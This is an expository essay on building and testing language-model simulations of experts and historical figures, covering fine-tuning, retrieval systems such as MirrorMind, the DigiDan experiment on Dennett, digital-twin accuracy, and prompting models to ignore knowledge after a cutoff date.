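Fine-tuning starts from examples of what the model should write. Suppose one example consists of Hooker's letter about Naudin, *x*, and Darwin's reply, made up of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to *y*ₙ. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, written together as θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(θ) = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

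Each *p* is the probability that the model gives to Darwin's actual next word, given Hooker's letter and the words of the reply so far. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. The minus sign turns this into a penalty that grows as the probability of Darwin's word falls. After "I cannot think it will", for instance, the model might give "hold" a probability of 5%, which adds about 3.0 to the total. If training raises the probability to 40%, the word adds only about 0.9. The computer works out which small change to each number in θ would reduce the total, makes those changes and moves on to more examples.

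Only the words of the reply count towards the penalty, so the model learns to write Darwin's letters and not Hooker's. *TUDUM* (2026) uses the same objective to teach a model to reason in Turkish, which shows how much what a model learns depends on the examples.

The formula scores every word in the same way, which is a problem for anyone copying an expert's judgement. Darwin's verdict on Naudin depends entirely on the word "cannot", but that word is only one term in the sum. A model can greatly reduce its penalty by learning his vocabulary, rhythm and favourite phrases, which occur on every page, while still getting his verdicts wrong.

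In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on astronomy from before Copernicus, when the standard view put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The original and fine-tuned models then completed 112 sentence openings in a period style, several times each. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the share of completions that explained the sky in premodern terms, such as celestial spheres, from about 31% to 65%. But among those premodern completions, the share that clearly put the Earth at the centre hardly changed, staying at 23–24%. Sun-centred answers became rarer, but mostly vague ones replaced them. One completion in period prose still explained that the Sun seems to travel through the zodiac "due to the motion of the earth".

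So the training changed the model's manner much more than its position. Light training had the same effect on Sturgeon and colleagues' historical figures. A more drastic remedy is to train a model from scratch on period text alone.

The form of the training examples also matters. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports on fine-tuning GPT-4o to write like 30 living authors. Each example paired a description of a passage's content with the passage itself, so the model learned to put given content into the author's words. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes training on each author's complete books, except for the passage to be used in testing, so that the model would not have seen it. Pairs of descriptions and passages suit the imitation of a novelist's voice, but someone else supplies the content, and a simulated expert has to supply the content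 itself. A builder would rather have pairs that record the expert's judgment, such as a letter and the expert's answer, or a manuscript and the expert's review.

Experts leave a limited number of question-and-answer examples. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could draw on Dennett's published works for their model of him, but most of what is in books isn't written as answers to questions. For comparison, the Turkish project used 15,991 examples and had a second language model write the mathematical reasoning. Someone building a simulation of Darwin could make up the shortfall with synthetic examples, as Digital Einstein's team did, but those examples would reflect another model's idea of Darwin.

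Some researchers hope to extract an expert's reasoning from published papers. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) holds that publications, and their introductions in particular, naturally show how an author solves problems. If so, an ordinary scientist's papers contain much more of their reasoning than Medawar thought.

*CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) contains 1,389 chains of reasoning built on a similar basis. A language model extracted each chain from a paper's introduction and discussion, as three to six steps leading from what scientists already knew to the new hypothesis. Bouras checked 678 steps and judged that the text supported 676 of them. But a step in a paper may not have occurred to anyone until the paper was written. In 59% of the chains, the main pattern was a gap in earlier research that the new paper fills, and scientists learn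 to write introductions that way whatever led them to the work.

Fine-tuning on these chains taught a small model to lay out its hypotheses in the required form every time, which it had never done before. Three experts gave the hypotheses an average of 3.84 out of 5. The model had learned to present an argument as scientists do in print, but the papers don't contain the evidence needed to tell whether it had also learned to find one as they do.

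### MirrorMind, a system that looks things up

Retrieval searches the expert's record for each question and leaves the model unchanged. *MirrorMind* (2025) presents an elaborate version that simulates an individual scientist from papers and, where they exist, notes and transcripts. The system keeps its information about the scientist in three stores.

The first store contains the documents themselves, cut into passages, each with its source and date. The system indexes the passages both by meaning and by exact words. To index by meaning, it turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search by meaning can connect a gardener's question about "odd-shaped flowers" to a passage on peloric snapdragons, even though the two share no words. It often misses technical terms, names and abbreviations, which a keyword search finds reliably.

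The second store contains summaries of periods in the scientist's career. A language model writes short-term summaries, combines them into monthly ones, and combines those into yearly ones. It is instructed to look for ideas that matured and for changes in focus or method. The third store contains a map of the scientist's main concepts and the links between them, along with a description of how the scientist reasons and writes. A language model also draws this map and updates it as it reads more.

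Imagine that somebody has built all this for Darwin, and the gardener asks why the odd-shaped flowers came back. The system answers in four stages:

1. It writes the concept map and the description of Darwin's reasoning into the model's instructions.
2. It searches the period summaries for the relevant part of his career, which here would be the 1860s, when he was working on inheritance, and not his years on barnacles.
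3. It uses that summary to rewrite the question, perhaps adding "peloric" and "latent tendency", and searches the passages with both indexes.
4. It puts the description, the summary and the best passages into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

The third stage produces two ranked lists of passages, and the system merges them by a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, a passage in position *r* on a list earns 1/(60 + *r*) points, and its score is the total from both lists. Here is how three passages might do:

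| Passage | Position by meaning | Position by keyword | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1/70 + 1/61 = 0.0307 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| C | 1 | not on the list | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

Passage B ranks first, although neither search put it first, because the method favors passages found by both searches. This is usually sensible, but it can push down the passages that make an expert's record valuable. Passage C might be the only letter in which Darwin admitted a doubt, and it might share no words with the question. It would rank below even a passage that came 60th on both lists, which scores 1/120 + 1/120, or 0.0167. The system passes on only the top-ranked passages, so the model might never receive the letter.

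In this design, a language model does the job that PUFF's engineers did, but it infers how the expert thinks from examples instead of hours of conversation. The procedure has no step at which the expert corrects the resulting description, although a living scientist could at least read it and object. If the model mistakes Darwin's cautious phrasing for cautious reasoning, the mistake goes into the description and then into the instructions for every answer.

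### Guessing a scientist's next paper

To test their copies, MirrorMind's developers built a benchmark called Sci-Twin from the publications of 200 randomly chosen authors, each with 30 to 60 papers. Half of the questions ask whether the author has worked on a certain topic. The other half give the system the author's recent papers and ask which of ten candidate papers the author wrote next. Each candidate is shown as a summary written by a language model, so the author's phrasing can't reveal the answer.

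Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The language model Qwen3-14B chose the right paper 37.4% of the time without any memory system and 49.3% with MirrorMind. Its top three choices included the right paper 57.0% of the time without the memory system and 73.0% with it. GPT-4o-mini's first choice was right 42.1% of the time without MirrorMind and 52.4% with it.

The memory system added 12 points to the score of the plain model, which was already 27 points better than chance. Little of that gain depended on modelling a scientist's mind. MemoryOS, a general-purpose memory system, reached 46.8% with the same language model, so MirrorMind's particular design added about two and a half points.

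How hard the test is depends on the nine wrong answers. If they come from distant subjects, recognising the topic is enough. *MirrorMind* also includes a harder test, in which the system sees one paper and has to pick the keywords of the same author's next paper. There the wrong answers come mainly from papers in the same journal or conference, or from works that the first paper cites. These are the first-choice results for both tests with Qwen3-14B:

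| Memory system | Next paper | Next paper's keywords |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 49.0% |
| mem0 | 38.3% | 53.0% |
| MemoryOS | 46.8% | 49.7% |
| MirrorMind | 49.3% | 53.0% |

In the harder test, MirrorMind's advantage over using no memory shrinks to four points, and mem0, another general-purpose system, does equally well. The test has 151 questions, so four points means six more correct answers.

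The test shows that a system can predict where a scientist's work is heading. It can't establish that the system thinks like the scientist, which is how its developers describe it. Often the subject of the scientist's earlier work is enough to make the prediction, because scientists tend to stay with a subject for which they have the equipment, the grant and the students. A system could therefore do well by matching topics, without following any of the scientist's reasoning. Even a system that reasoned exactly like the scientist could fail if a co-author had suggested the next project. The test also ignores whether the next paper was a good idea, so a system gets full credit for correctly predicting that a scientist will waste two years on a project.

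Other tests of MirrorMind come closer to measuring whether its copies are useful. In one, the system looked for research ideas that a general model judged feasible but that were not obvious to the copy of the researcher, on the theory that the researcher would overlook them. For this, the copy needs to share the researcher's blind spots but doesn't need to be right about science. Researchers compared the ideas with a general model's, without knowing which were which, and preferred MirrorMind's 60% of the time. That lead is modest, and the test covered only 15 scholars.

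In another test, copies of up to 24 scientists helped plan answers to very hard questions that cross several fields. The share of right answers rose from 6% to 12%, but on 50 questions that means six instead of three, which could easily be due to chance. The plans were also not very specific to the scientists being copied. For a question about the magnetic properties of iron compounds, the copies' combined plan was one that almost any chemist could have written: review the literature, model the compounds on a computer, make them, measure them and compare the results.

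A test of reasoning would need the options the scientist weighed and the reasons for choosing one, which papers leave out. Air Street Press suggests training one model on papers alone and another on papers plus decision logs, then having both rank possible next experiments on unfamiliar projects before anyone knows the results. Logs that help only in the laboratory that kept them would still be useful there as institutional memory, but if they also help elsewhere, they record research taste in a form that others can use.

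## How closely simulations match the people they copy

Sci-Twin tests whether a system can predict a scientist's next subject, which it can often do by matching topics. A stricter test compares the copy's answers with the person's own answers to the same questions. Daniel Dennett could take part in such a test because he was still alive when Schwitzgebel and colleagues built their model of him.

### Telling Dennett from his copy

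The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions about recurring themes in his work, such as consciousness, free will and God, and he answered each in a short paragraph. Then they collected four replies to each question from the model, which they named DigiDan. They threw out replies that were too short, but never picked any for their quality.

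Twenty-five experts on Dennett, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of his work, saw the five replies to each question in random order and guessed which one was his. A random guess had a 20% chance of being right. The researchers expected the experts to choose correctly at least 80% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well, at 48%. A third group, recruited online, had mostly never heard of Dennett and was asked to pick out the reply of "a well-known philosopher". They were right 24% of the time, barely better than chance.

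Experts picked Dennett's real reply over four machine replies 51% of the time. This figure makes a typical machine reply look better than it was, because an expert went wrong whenever any one of the four looked more like Dennett than the real reply did. Someone who consults a simulated expert normally sees one reply, not the most convincing of four. Each machine reply drew about 12% of the choices on average. The experts also rated every reply from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). Dennett's own replies averaged 3.73 and DigiDan's 2.34.

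However, some of the experts' successes had little to do with philosophy. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, and some noticed that Dennett wrote "Dave" and "Jerry" where DigiDan used surnames. A copy can therefore fail this kind of test over a nickname even when it gets the opinion right. DigiDan also passed on one question while getting Dennett's opinion wrong. Asked whether a robot could ever have beliefs, Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they cannot act on them. Only 5 of the 25 experts chose that reply, while 11 chose one in which DigiDan suggested that some existing robots already have beliefs.

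The experts had good reason to choose DigiDan's answer, because they recognised in it the view that dominates Dennett's work. Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that Dennett was best known in the 1970s and 1980s for the view that a thing has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is an effective way to predict what it will do. On that view, chess computers have beliefs. Dennett became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but those later writings are a small part of his work. His view had also changed less than his reply suggested. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to it, because he still thought of chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about the pieces.

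Schwitzgebel describes a copy like DigiDan as a snapshot, or an average, of a person's output over time. When a reader of his blog proposed giving later writings more weight, he agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text could make the copy strange or unstable. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out a similar problem with simulations of whole professions. Because language models mostly reflect the past, a simulated community of physicists may be slow to follow when real physicists change their minds.

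Experts' failure to spot the original therefore shows only that one of DigiDan's replies matched their idea of Dennett better than his own reply did, in a single paragraph and with no chance to ask a follow-up question. It doesn't establish that Dennett would have agreed with the reply, or that it was true. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assumed that experts would have told the two apart in a proper conversation, and they warned that DigiDan did not reliably give Dennett's views. The experts gave 1.20 out of 5 to a reply that compared treating chimpanzees humanely to treating a stone well, and the same score to one that called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. The online participants gave the second reply 3.59 for resemblance to a real philosopher. Errors like these are hardest to notice for people who haven't read the expert, who also have the most use for a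 copy.

The experiment also didn't test ordinary GPT-3 with an instruction to answer as Dennett. All four machine replies came from the fine-tuned model, so the results don't show how much the three million words and word fragments of training text contributed.

Newer models have taken related tests. Physicians have judged Dr. CaBot's case discussions blind, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports an experiment in which 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared machine imitations of literary authors with imitations by skilled human writers. When the models worked only from examples in their prompts, the trained readers preferred the human versions for faithfulness to the author's style by about six to one, while the other readers had no clear preference. After the models were trained on the authors'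 books, readers preferred the machine versions. Because the human versions were also imitations, the experiment shows which imitation readers prefer, whereas the Dennett experiment compared DigiDan with Dennett himself. It also concerns style, and Schwitzgebel thinks in retrospect that DigiDan captured Dennett's content better than his wit.

### A researcher's habits on a new topic

Dennett had already published on the subjects of his ten questions. To answer a question an expert never discussed, a copy would need to have learned how the expert thinks. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, by Yuxuan Gu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology, tests for this using the papers of 217 AI researchers. The main results come from 100 prominent ones, whose papers doctoral students annotated by hand.

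Gu and colleagues sorted each researcher's papers by topic. They tested models on the most recent topic and used the earlier topics as the history a model could learn from. In each trial, the model received a description of the problem behind one of the recent papers and had to propose an approach and a solution, as the researcher would. For example, one researcher had earlier written about how models interpret sentences joined by "and" or "or", and the test paper was about whether language models can teach weaker ones.

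The design depends on testing the model on a different topic from the one in the researcher's history. If the topics were the same, a model could do well by reusing the researcher's favourite methods and technical terms. Terms from work on "and" and "or" are little use for a problem about teaching. The model could still draw on how the researcher frames a problem, what they are willing to trade away, how they build an argument, and which methods they avoid on principle. These are close to what people mean by research taste.

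Each test was run under five conditions, which differ in what the model receives besides the problem. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for premise consistency, which is how closely a proposal's starting point matches the researcher's usual assumptions and way of framing problems.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
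|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.03 | 4.16 |
| Papers by other researchers | 2.74 | 4.08 |
| The researcher's earlier papers on other topics | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| The researcher's other papers on the test topic | 3.55 | 4.51 |
| The core idea of the test paper itself | 3.77 | 4.64 |

Giving Llama 3.1 the researcher's earlier work on other topics made its proposals no better or worse than giving it no history. Those proposals scored 0.28 higher than ones based on other people's papers, which Gu and colleagues take as evidence that models respond to who the author is. But most of that gap arose because other people's papers made the proposals worse. The researcher's earlier work improved GPT-5.1's proposals slightly, by 0.10. Papers on the test topic helped both models much more.

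That last gain may not come from knowing the researcher, because papers on the same topic also show which methods are current in the field. A sixth condition that supplied someone else's papers on the same topic would have helped test this.

The scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 scored 4.16 when given no information about the researcher, and the scoring guide defines a 4 as capturing the researcher's core ways of thinking to a high degree. Llama 3.1 scored lower even when given the researcher's actual idea. Either prominent AI researchers frame problems much as a capable general model would, or the judge gave good proposals high scores regardless of whose thinking they resembled. GPT-5.1's training data may also have included the test papers.

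Human judges were much more critical. Three doctoral students examined 100 of GPT-5.1's proposals, one for each researcher, which the model wrote after being given the researcher's earlier work on other topics. They judged that 9% had nothing to do with how the researcher thinks, 51% simply imitated past work, 38% were failed attempts to reproduce the researcher's thinking, and 2% were successful ones. When the model was given papers on the test topic, 4% were successful. Agreement among the students was moderate.

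Training didn't help much either. Gu and colleagues first trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 for each researcher, which left premise consistency almost unchanged at 3.05. Then they trained one model on all the researchers' papers, each paired with a description of its author. This model's output shared many more words with the real papers, but its premise consistency fell to 2.81. Another model, Qwen 3, fell from 3.51 to 2.71 after the same training. Gu and colleagues suspect that training on many people at once averages out what is distinctive about each of them.

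Detailed instructions worked better. In one method, the model drafts a proposal, looks up relevant details in the researcher's past papers, and rewrites the draft to fit a profile of the researcher. This raised Qwen 3's score to 4.01. But the profile's five headings are also the judge's scoring criteria, so part of the gain may come from giving the model those criteria.

### What the typical answer scores

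Researchers who study ordinary people can compare simulations, called digital twins, with the originals on a far larger scale. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) describes the most thorough test so far, which a group based mainly at Columbia University ran on 1,784 Americans. Each participant had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The language model GPT-4.1 simulated each person with all of those answers in its prompt. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a certain job.

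The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer came to the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is 1, the length of the scale is 6, and the accuracy is 0.833. These are the averages over all outcomes, together with the correlation between twins and people, which measures how well the twins tell one person from another:

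| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds because random answers score 0.629, since even a bad guess is rarely far off on a short scale. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 without any information about the person, so the full set of answers added only 0.014, or about 5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Nearly all of this improvement came from the 14 demographic facts, and the difference in accuracy between using those facts and using the full set was too small to be statistically reliable.

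The correlation improved more, though it is still weak, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the twins with full data rank the two people correctly.

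The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave when given no personal information (0.175 of the scale away on average) than to those of the people they were copying (0.252 away).

The twins also scored lower than a simple baseline that the original study didn't include. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed the data for 133 of the outcomes and predicted each person's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers, which ignores what makes that person different. This average scored 76.91 out of 100, against 75.80 for the best version of the twins. It also scored higher than the copies in three other datasets, including one from a political survey. The average can't replace a survey because it requires real people's answers, but any copy said to capture an individual should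 score higher than it.

The twins still contained some information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer from both the people's answers and the twins' predictions, leaving only the differences between individuals. The twins accounted for 4.44% of the remaining variation. When the researchers shuffled the twins so that each was matched with the wrong person, the figure never rose above 0.04%. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

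### How well could a copy do?

No copy can match a person perfectly, because people sometimes answer the same question differently two weeks later. The rate at which they repeat their answers is called the self-consistency ceiling, and researchers often report a copy's accuracy as a share of it. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which copies of more than 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews, reached 85% of the ceiling.

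The agreement between a person's repeated answers is a fair benchmark for a copy, but calling it a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a copy that learned the person's settled view could exceed it. If an expert says yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, two of her answers will agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A copy that always says yes would agree with her 80% of the time.

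Another problem is that the average answer is already almost as accurate as people's own repeated answers. In a set of survey tasks that the Columbia participants took twice, their repeated answers scored 81.63 for accuracy and their twins scored 72.65, or 89% of the participants' own score. Ahn and colleagues calculate that the average answer, which uses no information about the individual, scored 75.56, or 93%.

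*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can predict how someone's opinion will respond to something new. The researchers questioned 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and a chatbot then interviewed them about their reasons. Models read the interviews and predicted how each person would react to a changed situation, such as the authorities keeping camera footage for only two days and looking at it only after something has gone wrong. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale.

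| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 85.66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model | 68.61% | 80% |
| The most common answer | 58.18% | 68% |
| Random guessing | 43.12% | 50% |

The best model reached 68.61 ÷ 85.66, or 80% of the ceiling, although random guessing reaches half of it. A fairer calculation starts from the most common answer and asks how much of the remaining distance the model covered:

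(68.61 − 58.18) ÷ (85.66 − 58.18) = 10.43 ÷ 27.48 = 38%

Even this estimate is approximate, because the ceiling comes from only 13 people who took the test twice. Given the margin of error, the ceiling could range from 80.9% to 90.4%, which would put the model about 32% to 46% of the way there. The generous rule for counting an answer as correct also makes the most common answer look more accurate than it is. When answers are converted to a five-point scale, the model's average error is 1.18 points, compared with 2.54 for the most common answer and 0.68 for people's own repeated answers.

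Li and colleagues also tested the model with mismatched interviews, a comparison that Gu and colleagues left out. GPT-4o predicted 63.11% of the reactions correctly when it had the person's interview on the topic in question. Its accuracy was 44.64% with the same person's interview on a different topic, 39.30% with a different person's interview on the right topic, and 39.83% with only demographic facts. So the interview had to match both the person and the topic to improve accuracy much. The model seems to have matched the question to related remarks in the interview, without learning a way of reasoning that it could apply to other topics.

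Longer interviews didn't help the model predict changes of opinion. With another model, from the Qwen family, accuracy was the same in 43% of cases however much of the interview it received. On each topic, the full interview was the single best choice for only two of the 54 people. Accuracy depended mostly on a few revealing remarks. This suggests that, for a simulation of Darwin, one letter on the relevant subject may be more useful than many books about barnacles.

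The models had the most trouble predicting changes of mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's opinion would change only 49% of the time, and it usually erred by predicting no change. When it did detect a change, it usually got the direction right. By contrast, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compares how people and models revise their beliefs after seeing the opinions of others, and finds that the models gave way more than the people did. The models' changes corresponded only weakly to those of the individuals they were imitating. Sturgeon and colleagues' simulated historical figures also abandoned their beliefs after a single challenge. A simulated Darwin reading Mendel's paper would have to judge whether the evidence would change Darwin's mind, and these results give little reason to trust its answer, whether it is yes or no.

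### Why copies drift towards the typical person

If a guesser knows little about someone, the safest guess is whatever most people like them would say. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and a simple version looks like this:

best guess = group average + *w* × (what the record suggests − group average)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the reliability of the evidence about the individual. Suppose Victorian naturalists would on average rate the importance of either-or differences in heredity at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, while Darwin's record suggests he would rate it at 1. If *w* is one half, the best guess for Darwin is 3. Over many people and questions, this method minimizes error, but its guesses for people far from the average are consistently too close to the average.

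Language models don't calculate this formula, but their training pushes them in the same direction. They learn to predict what people write, so when a prompt leaves a question open, the model gives the common view. Peng and colleagues describe the base model as a starting assumption that personal information can shift, though not far enough. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd whose opinions people absorb without thinking. It argues that a model given a persona reproduces the most commonly expressed views of that sort of person, and minority views within the group disappear.

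This crowd is also partly a product of the model. The Columbia twins expressed more trust in other people than their originals did, expressed more comfort with hiring by algorithm, and gave socially desirable answers more often. They also tended to answer correctly the factual questions that the real participants got wrong. A twin that drifts towards the base model therefore answers more like someone better informed and more agreeable than the average American.

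More biographical detail doesn't cure this, and Ahn and colleagues show why. They looked at people who had answered the same questions twice and split the ways in which individuals departed from the average into three parts:

- 38.8% was noise, which changed from one occasion to the next.
- 6.4% was a general tendency, such as giving high ratings to everything.
- 54.8% was stable but specific to the question.

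A description of someone's personality won't reveal that they like jazz or dislike coriander more than most people do. The twins captured about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions predicted 58% of those reactions, so a better-informed copy could have captured many more of them.

Some of that information was already in the twins' prompts. Ahn and colleagues fitted a standard statistical formula to the same personal records. In the new studies, it explained 9.0% of the individual variation, compared with 4.4% for the twins. In the repeated survey, it explained 15.4%, compared with 5.3%. The formula had an advantage because it could learn from how other participants had answered each question, but the twins' answers still clearly did not reflect some of the connections in the records.

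Fine-tuning the twins on people's answers made them more varied but not more accurate. In the Columbia studies, the typical spread of their answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the share of individual variation that they captured through reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. The twins disagreed with one another about as much as real people do, but the wrong twins held the unusual opinions. A panel of simulated experts can therefore show a realistic range of views even if its members don't resemble the people they are named after.

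### From ordinary people to outstanding experts

In the twin studies and HugAgent, members of the public answered survey questions, and Li and colleagues caution that scientific reasoning may work differently. In some ways, a famous expert should be easier to copy. A Columbia twin used about 128,000 characters of questionnaire text, roughly the length of a short novel, whereas DigiDan was trained on about two million words. General models are also trained on a great deal of text about Darwin and none about an anonymous survey participant. The Columbia twins were somewhat more accurate for people with more education.

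The record also helps more when it bears on the question. In the repeated survey, the twins captured 13.4% of the individual variation through question-specific reactions on ten questions about government policies, but 0.4% on the other questions. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personal records lacked the relevant information on those other questions or the model failed to use it. Either way, a copy of an expert will probably do best on subjects that the expert wrote about at length. That fits DigiDan's fairly good results on Dennett's favourite themes. It also fits the results for AI researchers, where earlier work on other subjects hardly helped. Those results are the only evidence here on how accomplished scientists approach new topics.

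Drift toward typical answers does more damage to a copy of an expert than to a copy of a survey participant. A market researcher who wants to know how a thousand shoppers will react can tolerate copies that are all a little too typical, but someone who consults a great scientist wants to know where that scientist would disagree with the field. Suppose a scientist and her typical colleague would agree about 90 of 100 research proposals and disagree about the other 10. A copy that always gives the colleague's verdict matches her 90% of the time but misses all 10 disagreements, which are the reason to consult her.

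Tests of simulated experts should therefore report separately on questions where the expert and colleagues disagree. Testers would have to put the same questions to the expert and several colleagues, then count how often the copy's answer matches the expert's when the colleagues' answers don't. Dennett's experiment could have included replies from a few other philosophers and a general model. For a dead expert, testers would have to use opinions that the expert and contemporaries left on the same questions, such as reviews of the same book, and the builder would have to keep the expert's answers out of the copy's training data.

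No self-consistency ceiling is available for experts either. Nobody reports having asked Dennett the ten questions a second time, and nobody can retest Darwin. Letters to different correspondents about the same problem would give a rough estimate, if they were written close enough together that different answers meant wavering rather than a change of mind. Experts might repeat themselves more reliably than the public on subjects they have thought about for decades, in which case their own inconsistency would explain less of the mismatch between them and their copies.

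The copy's consistency is easier to check, since anyone can ask it the same question again. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tested this by having models fill in questionnaires in place of computer security experts. The models agreed only weakly with the individual experts and often failed to repeat their own answers between runs. The paper recommends treating a simulated expert's reply as one random draw from the many the model could have given, useful for exploring ideas but no substitute for the expert's judgement. DigiDan's four replies about robots show how much such replies can vary. One suggested that robots with beliefs already exist, and another said that building one would be very difficult and that it knew of nobody who was trying.

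## Keeping later knowledge out of a figure from the past

The model of Dennett sometimes lagged behind Dennett's own thinking. A simulation of Darwin that runs on a modern language model has the opposite problem, because the language model has already learned Mendel's laws and what Darwin got wrong.

Sometimes the later knowledge is obvious. NEPM's *WMass AI company uses digital replicas of historical figures to highlight America250* mentions AI replicas of historical figures that PragerU, a conservative media group, made for an exhibit in Washington. The AI John Adams referred to Ben Shapiro, a living right-wing commentator. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association told NEPM that an AI Thomas Jefferson would always have "a little bit of 2026 in there".

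Anyone who has heard of Shapiro can spot that mistake. It would be harder to notice a simulated Darwin that never mentioned Mendel but took an unusual interest in the ratio of ordinary snapdragons to peloric ones. A historian might conclude that Darwin had come close to Mendel's discovery. The same leak of later knowledge would ruin a test of the simulation's insight, because if it proposed that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor, nobody could tell whether it had worked this out from the counts or repeated a textbook.

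Modern norms enter these simulations along with modern facts. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) describes a literary scholar who asked a model for the first chapter of a prize-worthy novel from 2005 and then one from 2015. Changing the year made little difference. When he tried the 1920s, the model's safety training got in the way, because writers of that time were sometimes more openly racist than current models will readily be.

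### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three large models with three kinds of question. Some questions asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who the American president is. Others asked for the meaning of a word such as "TikTok", which in 2010 suggested only the sound of a clock. The hardest questions concerned the consequences of later events. For instance, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

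The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for facts and 70.0% for word meanings, but only 19.2% for knock-on effects. The gardener's question is most like the Olympics question. The gardener's question doesn't mention Mendel, but a modern model's answer to it depends on his work.

Better instructions help models keep to a cutoff date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had models first restate their cutoff and then recall a few relevant facts with their dates. On a filtered set of the knock-on questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. In another test, which asked whether a named event had ever occurred, Llama 3.3 70B's average rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. A model can more easily pass that test while still using later knowledge, because it can identify a named battle as later than the cutoff and answer no.

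Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used a stricter test. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use nothing from after the start of 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes. Others happened afterwards, so the models really were ignorant of them. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

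Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that then happens scores 0.04, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, models would do equally well on both sets of questions, but it removed only 48% of the gap in scores.

A comparison of two models on the same questions, from late 2024, suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, whose training stopped in September 2024 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have seen.

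Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether later knowledge influenced its answer. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations that were free of later references 98.8% of the time, yet they benefited more from leaked knowledge than the other models did. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better at the knock-on questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 about 14%. The two results seem to conflict, but Gao and colleagues counted whether a model switched answers, whereas a probability can reveal a smaller influence. A reasoning model may be good at working out what someone in 2018 ought to say and still give answers that lean towards what actually happened.

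The instruction also worked much better for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, than for politics, where it closed 33%. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events is the hardest to suppress. If so, knowledge of great discoveries would also be hard to suppress, because Mendel's laws and relativity appear in many textbooks.

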